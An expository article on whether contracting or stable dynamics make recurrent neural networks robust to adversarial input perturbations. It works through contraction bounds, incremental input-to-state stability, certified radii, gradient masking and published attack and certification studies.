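# Does a Stable State Trajectory Make a Recurrent Network More Robust to Input Perturbations?

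## The claim and the concepts needed to test it

A recurrent neural network is a model for sequences such as speech, text or sensor readings. It takes its input one piece at a time and keeps a running vector of numbers, the state, which it updates at every step:

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), y_t = g(x_t)

Here u_t is the input at step t, x_t is the state, and the readout g turns the state into an output, such as a class label. Training adjusts the numerical weights inside f and g until the outputs fit a set of examples. In a common simple design, f is tanh(Wx_t + Uu_t), where the weight matrices W and U combine the old state with the new input and the tanh function maps each entry into the range from −1 to 1. The network's trajectory is the sequence of states it passes through on a given input. A feedforward network carries no state between steps and sends its input once through a fixed stack of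 layers.

A network whose state is a single number can show the problem. Let x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + u_t, starting from 0. On the inputs 1, 0, 0, 1, the state takes the values 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 1.125. Let the readout give "high" if the last state exceeds 1.1 and "low" otherwise, so the answer is "high". Lowering the first input by 0.1 changes the final state only to 1.1125, because each of the three later steps halves the error, and the answer is still "high". Lowering the last input by 0.1 instead gives a final state of 1.025, which changes the answer to "low". If all four inputs fall by 0.1, the errors add up to 0.1875 in the final state.

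The claim under test is that networks with stable state trajectories are also more robust to changes in their input. The reasoning is that the dynamics pull a disturbed trajectory back toward the undisturbed one, so little of the disturbance is left when the readout acts. In the toy network, this happens for the early disturbance but not for the late one.

Researchers have made the claim in weaker and stronger forms. In *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*, Haber and Ruthotto (2017) state the negative half, that networks with unstable propagation are very sensitive to small input changes, as in adversarial attacks. In *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning*, Davydov and Bullo (2024) go further and cite work in which enforcing contraction, a strong form of stability, made several kinds of network more robust to adversarial perturbations. In *Noisy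 Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lim, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021) injected noise into the hidden states during training, which made the networks more robust to various input perturbations. According to their analysis, the noise favors more stable dynamics, but also flatter minima of the training loss and a larger classification margin (the distance between the examples and the decision boundary). Any of these three effects could explain the gain, so the result is consistent with the claim but doesn't show that stability is the cause.

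### Where the idea came from

Control engineers have worked with the idea longest. Aleksandr Lyapunov's 1892 theory concerns systems without inputs and describes whether a state displaced from its resting point stays near that point or returns to it. From the mid-1960s, George Zames and others built a separate theory of how systems transform their input signals. Sontag (2021), in *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior*, presents input-to-state stability as a way to combine the two.

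Davydov and Bullo trace contraction to Stefan Banach's work of 1922. Tran, Rüffer and Kellett (2016), in *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems*, find a closely related but unnamed property in German studies of forced oscillators. Contraction appeals to modern control researchers because it gives an explicit bound on error. Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021), in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, treat the error of a learned controller as an outside disturbance and bound how far it can push the system from its target trajectory. An attacker's change to the input could be treated as a disturbance in the same way.

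The idea came to deep learning from numerical analysis. In a residual network (ResNet), a widely used image classifier, each layer adds a correction to its input: Y_{j+1} = Y_j + hσ(Y_jK_j + b_j), where σ is a simple nonlinear function, K_j and b_j are the layer's weights, and h is a step size. Haber and Ruthotto built on the observation that this update is Euler's method for solving a differential equation, with the layers as time steps and the image as the starting point. Designers can therefore use known stability conditions for differential equations as rules for building networks.

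Neuroscientists developed a similar idea while trying to model how the brain produces reliable movements. Recurrent networks with strong internal feedback are poor models of this because they are prone to chaos and rapidly amplify noise. In the experiments of *Encoding Sensory and Motor Patterns as Time-Invariant Trajectories in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), a brief pulse pushed a trained network off its trajectory, and the network soon returned to it. Performance declined gradually as the pulses grew. The paper calls such a trajectory a "dynamic attractor", building on work by Laje and Buonomano from 2013.

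### Three ways for an input to enter

These traditions do not agree on what an input is, and much of the confusion about the claim starts there.

In the streamed case, the network receives a new input at every step, as the toy network above does, so a perturbation can arrive at any step, including the last. *Stable Recurrent Models* (Miller and Hardt, 2018) studies this case, and most speech and language applications fall under it.

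In the held case, the input stays constant while the state settles. Deep equilibrium models, also known as implicit networks, work this way. They solve x = Φ(Ax + Bu + b) for the state x, where u is the input, Φ is a simple nonlinear function, and A, B and b are weights, and then compute the output from x. Contraction guarantees that each input has exactly one solution, called its resting state, and that the network reaches it from any starting state. But a changed input has a different resting state, and because the change is still present when the network computes its output, more settling time does not remove its effect.

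In the starting-state case, the input sets x_0 and has no further influence. Residual networks work this way, as do most neural ODEs, which replace the stack of layers with a learned differential equation. In these networks, stability to changes in the starting state is therefore stability to changes in the input.

With a contraction factor of 0.5 throughout, the same change of 0.1 has quite different effects:

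| How the input enters | Toy network | Effect of a 0.1 change on the state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Streamed | x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + u_t | After four steps: 0.0125 if only the first input changes, 0.1 if only the last, 0.1875 if all do |
| Held | x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + u | Settles at 0.2 and stays there |
| Starting state | x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t, x_0 = u | 0.00625 after four steps, then toward 0 |

The dynamics in the last row shrink all differences between states equally, which does not make the network more robust. Suppose examples of one class start at 1 and those of the other at −1, and the sign of the final state determines the label. After four steps, the classes are at 0.0625 and −0.0625. The dynamics have shrunk both the perturbation and the gap between the classes by a factor of 16, so an attacker still has to move the input by 1 to flip the label, just as without the dynamics. To improve robustness,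 the network has to shrink harmful differences more than useful ones.

Haber and Ruthotto found the same difficulty in a small example. They sent points in the plane through ten identical residual layers, using three different weight matrices. When both eigenvalues of the matrix were 2, the nearby points (0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1) moved far apart. When both were −2, all the points collapsed toward the origin, which is stable but erases the differences that a classifier needs. When the eigenvalues were i and −i, the points rotated and kept their distances. Haber and Ruthotto therefore recommended eigenvalues with real parts near zero. They allowed that a moderately lossy network may help with noisy inputs. But although theirs is one of the founding papers for the claim, they advised against strong contraction, because too much loss "annihilates relevant differences in the input features".

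### What "stable" can mean

Let x_t and x′_t be two trajectories that receive the same inputs but start from different states. Three properties, each stronger than the last, describe how the gap between them changes.

Lyapunov stability means trajectories that start close enough together stay close. Formally, for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that ‖x_0 − x′_0‖ < δ implies ‖x_t − x′_t‖ < ε at all later times. The trajectories need not converge. The rotation in Haber and Ruthotto's example is stable in this sense, but its trajectories do not converge.

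Asymptotic stability also requires trajectories that start close enough together to converge, so that ‖x_t − x′_t‖ → 0 as t grows. It can hold around one trajectory and fail elsewhere. The update x_{t+1} = tanh(2x_t) has two attracting resting states, near 0.96 and −0.96. Trajectories that start near either state converge to it, but those that start at 0.01 and −0.01 end up at opposite states because they lie in different basins of attraction.

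Contraction rules this out because it applies to every pair of states, near or far: ‖f(x, u) − f(x′, u)‖ ≤ λ‖x − x′‖ for some contraction factor λ < 1 and all x, x′ and u. After t steps on the same inputs, the gap between two states is at most λ^t times its initial size. Some networks may contract only under a distance that weights some directions in state space more than others, in which case the ordinary distance can grow for a while before it shrinks. Tran and colleagues prove that contraction is equivalent to exponential convergence between trajectories. They allow for this temporary growth with a constant κ ≥ 1, so that the ordinary distance after t steps is at most κλ^t times its initial value. If an attacker needs only a brief deviation at the moment of readout, κ matters as much as λ.

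The literature uses these words loosely. Miller and Hardt call a recurrent model stable when it contracts. Haber and Ruthotto require that no eigenvalue has a positive real part and that the weights change slowly from layer to layer, which allows the rotation. A guarantee proved for one definition does not carry over to the other.

### A changed starting state and a changed input

All three definitions compare trajectories that start from different states and receive the same inputs. In an attack on a streamed network, the runs with and without the attack start from the same state, often zero, and receive different inputs. Stability to the starting state therefore does not directly measure how the network responds to an attack.

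For linear systems the gap closes by itself, since internal stability implies bounded responses to bounded inputs. For nonlinear ones it can stay wide open. Sontag's counterexample is the differential equation

dx/dt = −x + (x² + 1)u

With u = 0 this is dx/dt = −x, and every trajectory decays exponentially to zero. With u held at 1, the right-hand side becomes x² − x + 1, which is always positive, and a trajectory that starts at 0 reaches infinity at about t = 2.4. The state can grow without bound even when the input decays to zero. With u = 1/√(2t + 2) and a start at √2, for example, the solution is x = √(2t + 2). The x² term has no effect on the undisturbed system, so no test of that system would reveal it.

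This system is stable under only one input. Contraction in Miller and Hardt's sense must hold under every input, which excludes this example, but it doesn't limit how strongly a single step responds to its input. For example, the update x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + 1000u_t has a contraction factor of 0.5, but changing one input by 0.001 moves the next state by 1. A robustness guarantee therefore needs both a contraction factor below 1 and a Lipschitz constant for the input, which limits how far one step can move the state per unit of input change.

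With both in hand, stability does have a role to play. Once a perturbed input has displaced the state, the remaining steps start from a changed state, and contraction shrinks the displacement from then on. The property that expresses the combined effect is incremental input-to-state stability:

‖x_t − x′_t‖ ≤ β(‖x_0 − x′_0‖, t) + γ(max_s ‖u_s − u′_s‖)

The term β accounts for different starting states and fades with time. The term γ grows with the largest difference between the inputs and does not fade. If both runs start from the same state, β is zero and γ is the whole bound. For contracting classifiers, *Robustness Analysis of Classification Using Recurrent Neural Networks with Perturbed Sequential Input* (2022) derives a bound of this type, in which the largest deviation along the input sequence limits the difference in the final output.

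Researchers can confuse the two kinds of stability in experiments as easily as in theory. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) added random noise to the hidden state of game-playing and maze-solving networks at one moment and left the observations unchanged. The state returned to stable cycles, though in the games Bossfight and Bigfish it sometimes wandered for a long time first. This is evidence of stability to a changed state, but a test of input robustness would have changed the observations.

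### How researchers measure robustness

A worst-case perturbation can change a network's output far more than random noise of the same size. Suppose an output depends on n input values through a weighted sum w·u. A perturbation of length ε along w shifts the sum by ε‖w‖, while one in a random direction typically shifts it by about ε‖w‖/√n. With 10,000 input values, such as the pixels of a small image, the worst-case shift is about 100 times the typical random shift. Good performance under random noise is therefore weak evidence of robustness to attacks.

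An adversarial perturbation is a small change chosen to cause an error, and a norm measures its size. The ℓ∞ norm caps the change to each input value separately, while the ℓ2 norm caps the overall length of the change. For a sequence, it also matters whether the cap applies to each step or to the whole sequence. In the toy network, allowing a change of up to 0.1 at every step does nearly twice the damage of a single change of 0.1 at the end. For text, the natural measure is the number of altered words. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) used this measure in an early attack on recurrent networks, described in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*. They unrolled the recurrence into a long chain of ordinary layers so that they could compute gradients with respect to the input, then used those gradients to pick replacement words. Changing about 9 words in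 reviews averaging 71 words made a sentiment classifier misclassify all 2,000 of its training reviews.

The standard gradient attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes how the loss, a measure of the network's error, changes with each input value, takes a small step that increases the loss, moves the result back inside the norm bound if needed, and repeats. Kent (2022), in *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*, used a five-step variant that maximizes the change in the output. In an 18-layer ResNet, the perturbation grew about 747-fold between input and output. Kent expresses this as a Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential growth rate per layer, of about 0.37. Across a range of attack sizes, the average amplification was 781-fold for the 18-layer network and 847-fold for a 152-layer one. The deeper network was no less sensitive overall, even though its growth rate per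 layer was about eight times lower, so a growth rate per step is a poor guide to robustness without the number of steps.

Robust accuracy is the share of test examples that a network still classifies correctly under a specified attack. Since a stronger attack may find errors that a weaker one missed, any measured figure is an upper limit on accuracy under the strongest possible attack. AutoAttack runs a fixed set of attacks, which leaves researchers less room to choose weak ones that make a network look more robust. The set includes a random search that uses the network's outputs but not its gradients.

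Adversarial training is the most common defense. At each training step, it generates perturbed examples against the current network and trains the network on them. This can greatly raise robust accuracy without changing the architecture, so a fair test of stable dynamics must train the stable network and the comparison network in the same way.

Gradient masking is the most serious source of error in this field. It occurs when a network's gradients don't lead an attacker to damaging perturbations, even though such perturbations exist. For example, if a readout computes tanh(1000x) at x = 0.05, the gradient computed in 32-bit arithmetic is exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, so the network appears robust, even though lowering x by 0.1 flips the output from 1 to −1.

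Contracting networks need particular care when tested with gradient-based attacks, because contraction shrinks gradients as they travel back through the steps. A tiny gradient reflects true robustness if the output is flat across the whole permitted range, but the gradient is also tiny if the output is flat only at the tested point. A failed PGD attack does not show which is the case. Equilibrium networks and neural ODEs add a further risk because the attacker may have to approximate the gradient through an iterative solver. Gradient-free attacks help to expose masking, as does raising the perturbation limit. If accuracy stays high once the limit is large enough to turn any input into any other, the attack algorithm is failing to find perturbations that exist.

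## How contraction limits the effect of an input perturbation

A short calculation connects contraction, which concerns runs on the same inputs, to the effect of an attack, which changes the inputs.

Run the streamed network x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t) twice from the same starting state, once on the original inputs u_t and once on perturbed inputs u′_t. Let d_t = ‖x_t − x′_t‖ be the gap between the two states and e_t = ‖u_t − u′_t‖ the size of the perturbation at step t. The calculation rests on two assumptions, which must hold for all states and inputs:

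‖f(x, u) − f(x′, u)‖ ≤ λ‖x − x′‖, with λ < 1

‖f(x, u) − f(x, u′)‖ ≤ ℓ‖u − u′‖

The first is contraction with factor λ, and the second gives the network an input Lipschitz constant ℓ.

After the first perturbation, the two runs differ in both state and input. To handle one difference at a time, add and subtract f(x′_t, u_t):

x_{t+1} − x′_{t+1} = [f(x_t, u_t) − f(x′_t, u_t)] + [f(x′_t, u_t) − f(x′_t, u′_t)]

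In the first bracket only the states differ, so its size is at most λd_t. In the second only the inputs differ, so its size is at most ℓe_t. Therefore

d_{t+1} ≤ λd_t + ℓe_t

Each step shrinks the old gap and adds a new contribution. Since both runs start from the same state, d_0 = 0. Then d_1 ≤ ℓe_0, d_2 ≤ λℓe_0 + ℓe_1, d_3 ≤ λ²ℓe_0 + λℓe_1 + ℓe_2, and after T steps

d_T ≤ Σ ℓλ^(T−1−t) e_t, summed over t = 0, …, T−1

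If no single perturbation exceeds ε, the sum is a geometric series:

d_T ≤ ℓε(1 − λ^T)/(1 − λ) ≤ ℓε/(1 − λ)

So the gain from input to state is at most ℓ/(1 − λ), however long the sequence is. Without contraction there is no such limit. The sum is ℓεT after T steps at λ = 1, and about 138,000ℓε after 100 steps at λ = 1.1.

For the simple network tanh(Wx_t + Uu_t), both constants follow from the weights. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so λ = ‖W‖ and ℓ = ‖U‖ will do if ‖W‖ is below 1, where the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. (Both numbers depend on how one measures distance, so the same network may contract in one norm and not in another.)

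### A single pulse and a persistent perturbation

Let λ = 0.9, ℓ = 1 and ε = 0.01. If the attacker changes one input by 0.01, the state moves by at most 0.01 at that step. The gap between the perturbed and original states then shrinks by at least a tenth per step, so it is at most about 0.001 after 22 further steps. If the attacker changes every input by 0.01, the gap is at most 0.01 after one step, 0.019 after two and 0.0271 after three. This bound reaches 0.09 after 22 steps and approaches 0.1. With λ = 0.5, the gap from a single change falls below 0.001 within four further steps, and changing every input never moves the state by more than 0.02.

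| ℓ = 1, ε = 0.01 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit on the gain, ℓ/(1 − λ) | 10 | 2 |
| Pulse at the last step | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Pulse 22 steps before the last | 0.001 | 0.000000002 |
| Perturbation at every step of a long sequence | 0.1 | 0.02 |

As in the toy network, contraction does nothing against a pulse at the last step.

The one-number network x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + u_t reaches these limits exactly if the attacker pushes in the same direction at every step. Random noise has much less effect because its pushes partly cancel. If the noise at each step is independent with standard deviation 0.01, the standard deviation of the state error settles at 0.01/√(1 − λ²), or about 0.023, compared with 0.1 in the worst case. With λ = 0.99 the two figures are 0.07 and 1, so noise tests understate the worst case most in networks that contract slowly. Tsukamoto and colleagues prove bounds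 with the same pattern for continuous-time systems. Their limit on the gap under a bounded disturbance grows in proportion to 1/α, where α is the contraction rate. Under random noise, their limit on the mean squared gap grows in proportion to 1/α, so the typical gap grows only like 1/√α.

The best timing for an attack also depends on how the perturbation is limited. If each step has its own cap, the strongest attack on this one-number network perturbs every step by the full amount. If the Euclidean norm of the whole perturbation is capped at E, the strongest attack makes the perturbation at step t proportional to λ^(T−1−t), so most of it falls near the end of the sequence. This attack moves the state by at most ℓE/√(1 − λ²).

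Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, found this late timing in trained networks. They trained 100 small recurrent networks to predict the water levels in three simulated tanks, and ended training only when the norm of the recurrent weight matrix was below 1. For sequences of 1 to 100 steps, they then used gradient ascent to search for the pair of inputs with the largest ratio of output change to overall input change. Sensitivity fell until around the tenth step, because the search could also alter the starting state, whose influence fades, and then leveled off. In the worst pair they found for a long sequence, the two inputs were identical until near the end.

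Hamelbeck and Schiffer also tried 10 million random pairs, which consistently gave lower estimates than the search did, and the gap grew with sequence length. To get a guaranteed upper bound, they unrolled the network into a chain of layers and used an optimization program to find the smallest Lipschitz constant they could prove from the fact alone that the slope of tanh stays within fixed limits. This bound was less than 1% above the search's worst case for one-step sequences and about 30% above it for long ones.

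### From a bound on the state to a guarantee about the label

A limit on the state becomes a guarantee about the label once the readout is included. Suppose the readout computes a score for each class, s_i = C_i·x + b_i, and picks the class with the highest score. On the original input, let class i lead a rival class j by a margin m_j. A state change of size d alters this lead by at most ‖C_i − C_j‖d. The label therefore cannot change if, for every rival j,

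‖C_i − C_j‖ · ℓε/(1 − λ) < m_j

Or, solving for the size of the perturbation,

ε < m_j(1 − λ)/(ℓ‖C_i − C_j‖)

The smallest value of the right-hand side over all rivals is a certified radius, a perturbation size below which no attack can succeed. With λ = 0.9, ℓ = 1, a readout norm of 2 and a margin of 0.3, the radius is 0.015. Lowering λ to 0.5 raises the radius to 0.075.

Gradient masking cannot inflate this radius, because the calculation doesn't involve an attack. The radius holds equally for PGD, random search and methods not yet invented. But an input that fails the test may still be safe. In the toy network from the previous section, the final state of 1.125 exceeded the threshold by 0.025. The limit on the gain over four steps was 1.875, so the certified radius is about 0.0133, and lowering all four inputs by that much does bring the state down to the threshold. In larger networks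 the test is usually stricter than necessary, because it assumes that every step stretches the perturbation as much as the weights allow and that the stretched directions line up from step to step. An exact calculation is rarely practical, because computing a network's true Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, as Jafarpour (2022) notes in *Robustness of Neural Networks via Non-Euclidean Contraction Theory*, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases.

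The comparison between 0.015 and 0.075 assumes a fixed margin, but stronger contraction may change the margin because it also shrinks the effect of useful early inputs. With λ = 0.9, a signal of size 1 that arrives 22 steps before the last step contributes about 0.1 to the final state, and an attacker who changes every input by 0.01 can cancel it.

### The continuous-time version

Much of the theory is about differential equations, dx/dt = F(x, u), in which the state changes continuously. Contraction then has a rate c > 0 in place of a factor λ, and the gap between two trajectories with the same input shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct). If F also has a Lipschitz constant ℓ for its input, the gap d(t) between runs with different inputs satisfies

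dd/dt ≤ −cd + ℓe(t)

where e(t) is the size of the input difference. Solving this inequality for a perturbation that never exceeds ε gives the bound in Davydov and Bullo:

d(t) ≤ e^(−ct)d(0) + (ℓ/c)(1 − e^(−ct))ε

The limit on the gain is now ℓ/c, which matches the earlier formula. Advancing dx/dt = −cx + ℓu in short time steps of length h gives x_{k+1} = (1 − hc)x_k + hℓu_k, with contraction factor 1 − hc and input constant hℓ. The earlier formula then gives hℓ/(hc) = ℓ/c. With c = ℓ = 1, steps of 0.1 give a contraction factor of 0.9 and steps of 0.01 give 0.99, but the gain is 1 in both cases. The example above also had λ = 0.9 but a gain of 10, so the contraction factor alone does not determine the gain.

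The main modern source for this approach is the 1998 paper by Lohmiller and Slotine, who coined the term "contraction analysis", though mathematicians had proved related results in the 1950s. Their method follows the tiny displacement δx between two neighboring trajectories, which obeys the linear equation dδx/dt = Jδx, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of F with respect to the state. If every tiny displacement shrinks at rate c or faster, wherever the state is, then any path between two distant states also shrinks at least that fast, because the path consists of tiny displacements. The method also allows the measure of distance to vary with the state.

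Tsukamoto and colleagues adapt this argument to disturbances. They connect the undisturbed trajectory to the disturbed one by a family of intermediate trajectories, each subject to a fraction of the disturbance, from none to all of it. Contraction shortens the path between the two, while the disturbance lengthens it. Balancing these effects gives the same kind of limit as above, multiplied by a factor that depends on how unevenly the chosen distance weights different directions.

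These results limit the differences between trajectories but do not by themselves keep the trajectories bounded. Tsukamoto and colleagues give the example dx/dt = −x + e^t, which contracts at rate 1. Its solutions converge to one another, but they all grow without limit because the driving term e^t does.

Later surveys extended the theory to optimization, robotics and machine learning. A recent one, *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation*, by Bullo, Coogan and colleagues, considers an input that keeps changing. At each moment, the network moves toward the resting state for the current input. That resting state shifts by at most ℓ/c per unit of input change. If the input changes no faster than some rate r, the network's state eventually stays within ℓr/c² of the resting state. Faster contraction (a larger c) therefore makes the network follow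 its input more closely. Control engineers want this, but the network will follow an attacker's slow changes to the input just as closely.

### Incremental input-to-state stability

The bounds so far are special cases of incremental input-to-state stability. This property limits the gap between two runs to the sum of β, which depends on their starting states and the time t, and γ, which depends on the largest difference between their inputs. *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* (Bonassi, Farina and colleagues, 2021) states the exact conditions for recurrent networks. The function β must be zero when the starting states are equal, increase with the distance between them, and fall to zero as t grows. The function γ must be continuous, be zero when the inputs are equal, and increase without limit as the difference between them grows. The same β and γ must work for every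 pair of runs.

To show that contraction implies this property, repeat the earlier derivation without assuming that d_0 = 0. The starting gap adds the term λ^t d_0, so

d_t ≤ λ^t d_0 + (ℓ/(1 − λ)) max_s e_s

This fits the definition with β(r, t) = λ^t r, where r is the starting gap, and γ(r) = ℓr/(1 − λ), where r is the largest input difference. The proof uses the contraction assumption for β and the input Lipschitz constant for γ.

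Ordinary input-to-state stability is weaker than the incremental version. It bounds a single trajectory in terms of its starting state and input, which guarantees that bounded inputs produce bounded states. The incremental version compares two trajectories, so it can address the effect of an attack. Bonassi and colleagues also value it because the effect of a wrong starting state eventually fades. This is useful when engineers model a chemical plant, for example, with a recurrent network, because the network's state usually has no physical meaning and they cannot measure the right starting value.

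However, the definition doesn't require γ to be small or even proportional to the perturbation. For example, the network x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + sign(u_t)√|u_t| contracts with factor 0.5 and is incrementally input-to-state stable, with γ(r) = 2√(2r). But changing an input from 0 to 0.0001 moves the next state by 0.01, a hundredfold amplification, and a change of 0.00000001 is amplified ten thousandfold. The network has no input Lipschitz constant because the square root is infinitely steep at zero. We can therefore judge robustness from a proof of incremental stability only if the proof includes an estimate of γ.

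γ also applies equally to harmful and useful input changes. *A mathematical framework for time-delay reservoir computing analysis* (2026) argues that in reservoir computers, recurrent systems with fixed dynamics in which only the readout is trained, γ should grow slowly enough to suppress noise but not so slowly that different inputs become hard to tell apart. Jafarpour likewise argues that a smaller Lipschitz constant generally makes a network more robust but limits the functions it can represent.

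### What the contraction factor leaves out

The update x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + 1000u_t from the previous section has a small contraction factor but responds strongly to its input. In any linear network x_{t+1} = Wx_t + Uu_t, the term Uu_t cancels when we subtract one run from another with the same inputs. Multiplying U by 100 therefore leaves λ unchanged but makes every input perturbation move the state 100 times as far.

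For a classifier there is a complication. If the network starts at zero and the sign of the final state decides the label, multiplying U by 100 also multiplies the margin by 100, which cancels the effect on the label. For the argument to apply to labels, the rescaling has to affect harmful inputs more than useful ones. Consider a network with two inputs:

x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + s_t + an_t

Suppose s carries the information about the class and n is zero on all normal data. Suppose also that an example gives a final state of 1 and the label changes at 0. To change the label by altering only the last value of n, an attacker must change it by 1 if a = 1, but by only 0.01 if a = 100. Both networks have a contraction factor of 0.5 and give identical outputs on normal data, so neither a stability test nor ordinary accuracy would reveal the difference.

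Stacking recurrent layers raises a similar problem. Tsukamoto and colleagues show that when a second contracting layer takes the state of the first as its input, the two together still contract if the connection between them is bounded. But any deviation in the first layer's state perturbs the second layer's input, so the limits on their gains multiply. Two layers with λ = 0.9 and ℓ = 1 each have a limit of 10, so their combined limit is 100. A persistent perturbation of 0.01 could then move the second layer's state by up to 1.

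Control researchers treat contraction and robustness as separate properties. *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025), for example, defines each one separately. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) sets distinct goals for convergence of trajectories and sensitivity to input. It measures sensitivity by the incremental ℓ2 gain, which compares the overall size of the change in the output sequence with that of the change in the input sequence.

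Such a whole-sequence ratio can hide a large error at one step. In an example from Hamelbeck and Schiffer, changes of 4 and 3 in two successive inputs cause changes of 5 and 0 in the outputs. The overall size of the change is 5 for both inputs and outputs, so the ratio is 1. But the first output depends only on the first input, and it changed by 5 when that input changed by 4, a ratio of 1.25. Hamelbeck and Schiffer therefore calculate the ratio separately for each output, counting only the inputs up to that step.

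### Attacks as a control problem

To reach the limit ℓε/(1 − λ), an attacker has to choose perturbations whose effects add up, and the right choice depends on the network. In x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + u_t, a constant perturbation of 0.01 eventually moves the state by 0.1. In x_{t+1} = −0.9x_t + u_t, the effect of each perturbation changes sign at every step, so constant perturbations largely cancel and the deviation settles at about 0.005. Alternating between 0.01 and −0.01 brings the size of the deviation to the full 0.1. Both networks have the same contraction factor, input constant and worst case, but a test with a constant perturbation would make the second look 19 times as robust as the first.

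*Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin, 2020) treats this timing as a problem in control theory. A control signal normally steers a system toward a desired state. In this attack, the perturbation is the control signal, and it steers the network's state away from the region that produces the correct label.

The attacker starts with a function V of the state that decreases as the network approaches the correct decision. At each step, the attacker calculates how V changes with the state and how the state changes with the current input. Multiplying these two derivatives gives the effect of each input value on V. The attacker then shifts every input value by a fixed amount α in the direction that increases V. This requires only the current input, the current state and the network's weights, so the attacker can alter a live signal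 without knowing later inputs. Earlier perturbations still affect later ones because they change the state from which the later ones are calculated.

Choosing the best push at each step need not give the best result at the end. Deka and colleagues therefore also formulated the attack as an optimal control problem, in which the attacker plans the whole perturbation δ(t) in advance to minimize

−V(h(T)) + ∫ δ(s)ᵀR(s)δ(s) ds

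Here h(T) is the final state, the integral penalizes large perturbations, and R sets the weight of the penalty. They compared the two methods on a small gated recurrent network that classified sine waves by their period. In the example they show, the network classified the original wave correctly with over 99.8% confidence. With perturbations of at most 0.15, both methods made it choose the wrong class with over 94% confidence. The simple step-by-step perturbation changed sign at about the same times as the planned one.

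The attacks also worked on more realistic tasks. A simple recurrent network that read images of handwritten digits one row at a time classified 96% of the original test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 61% when each pixel could change by up to 0.05, to 30% at 0.1 and to 13% at 0.2. Another network identified a person's activity from motion sensors. Attacks succeeded on every tested example of sitting and standing, but on only 21% of those of lying down. The recurrent weights were the same for all activities, so a single stability figure for the network could not have predicted this difference. A larger margin for lying down would explain it, but Deka and colleagues did not measure margins.

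They did not constrain these networks to contract, so the experiments show what well-timed perturbations can do in general, but not how much contraction would have helped. Their theory is also of limited use for that question. They derive an upper bound on the gap between the original and perturbed trajectories, and conclude that the state weights are more critical than the input weights because the state weights enter the bound through an exponential and the input weights only as a multiplier. That is a reasonable concern for networks in which gaps grow, but the bound relies on ordinary matrix norms, which are never negative, so it grows exponentially even for dx/dt = −x + u, where the true gap stays bounded. In a contracting network, raising λ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the limit ℓ/(1 − λ) tenfold, as does multiplying ℓ by 10.

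Deka and colleagues get sharper results with the matrix measure, μ(A) = lim (‖I + θA‖ − 1)/θ as θ falls to zero. This is the fastest rate at which dx/dt = Ax can stretch a vector at a given moment, and it is negative if every vector shrinks. They prove that some perturbation makes the trajectories separate steadily whenever μ(−A) < 0, where A is the Jacobian averaged over the states between the two trajectories. Under this condition, every gap grows without further perturbation. A contracting network cannot meet the condition in the norm in which it contracts, because μ(A) ≤ −c in that norm, and therefore μ(−A) ≥ c. A tanh network that does not contract also cannot meet it throughout its state space, because its states stay between −1 and 1 and cannot keep moving apart.

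However, an attack can succeed even if the trajectories stop separating. In the network x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + u_t, adding 0.01 to every input eventually raises the state by almost 0.1. If the original state stays 0.05 below the decision boundary, the label changes after seven steps.

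## Why networks with stable eigenvalues can still amplify perturbations

Proving that a trained network contracts can be hard, so researchers often check the eigenvalues of its recurrent weight matrix instead. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The spectral radius ρ is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue. In a linear network x_{t+1} = Wx_t + Uu_t, a displacement d of the state becomes W^k d after k steps, and every displacement eventually decays if and only if ρ(W) is below 1. Even then, a displacement can grow a great deal before it decays.

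Take a network whose state consists of two numbers, a and b:

a_{t+1} = 0.9a_t + 10b_t, b_{t+1} = 0.9b_t

Its matrix is W = [[0.9, 10], [0, 0.9]], and both eigenvalues are 0.9. If a perturbation raises b by 1, then k steps later a is higher by 10k·0.9^(k−1):

| Steps after the perturbation | 1 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 63 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in b | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
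| Change in a | 10 | 32.8 | 38.7 | 38.7 | 27.0 | 2.9 | 0.9 |

The change in a peaks at about 38.7 and stays above 1 until step 63. If the perturbation instead adds 1 to b at every step, b settles 10 higher and a settles 1,000 higher. The one-number network x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + u_t has the same eigenvalue, but the same persistent perturbation moves its state by only 10.

Growth of this kind comes from eigenvectors that lie close together. If the last entry of W is lowered to 0.8, the eigenvectors point along (1, 0) and (−100, 1), which are almost parallel. The perturbation (0, 1) is the sum of (100, 0) and (−100, 1), two large vectors that nearly cancel. The first shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step and the second by 0.8, so they soon stop cancelling. After six steps, they contribute about 53 and −26 to a, for a total change of 27. A normal matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors,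 so this cancellation cannot occur. Its norm equals its spectral radius, so if ρ is below 1, every displacement shrinks at every step. Only non-normal matrices can combine stable eigenvalues with temporary growth, which is called transient amplification.

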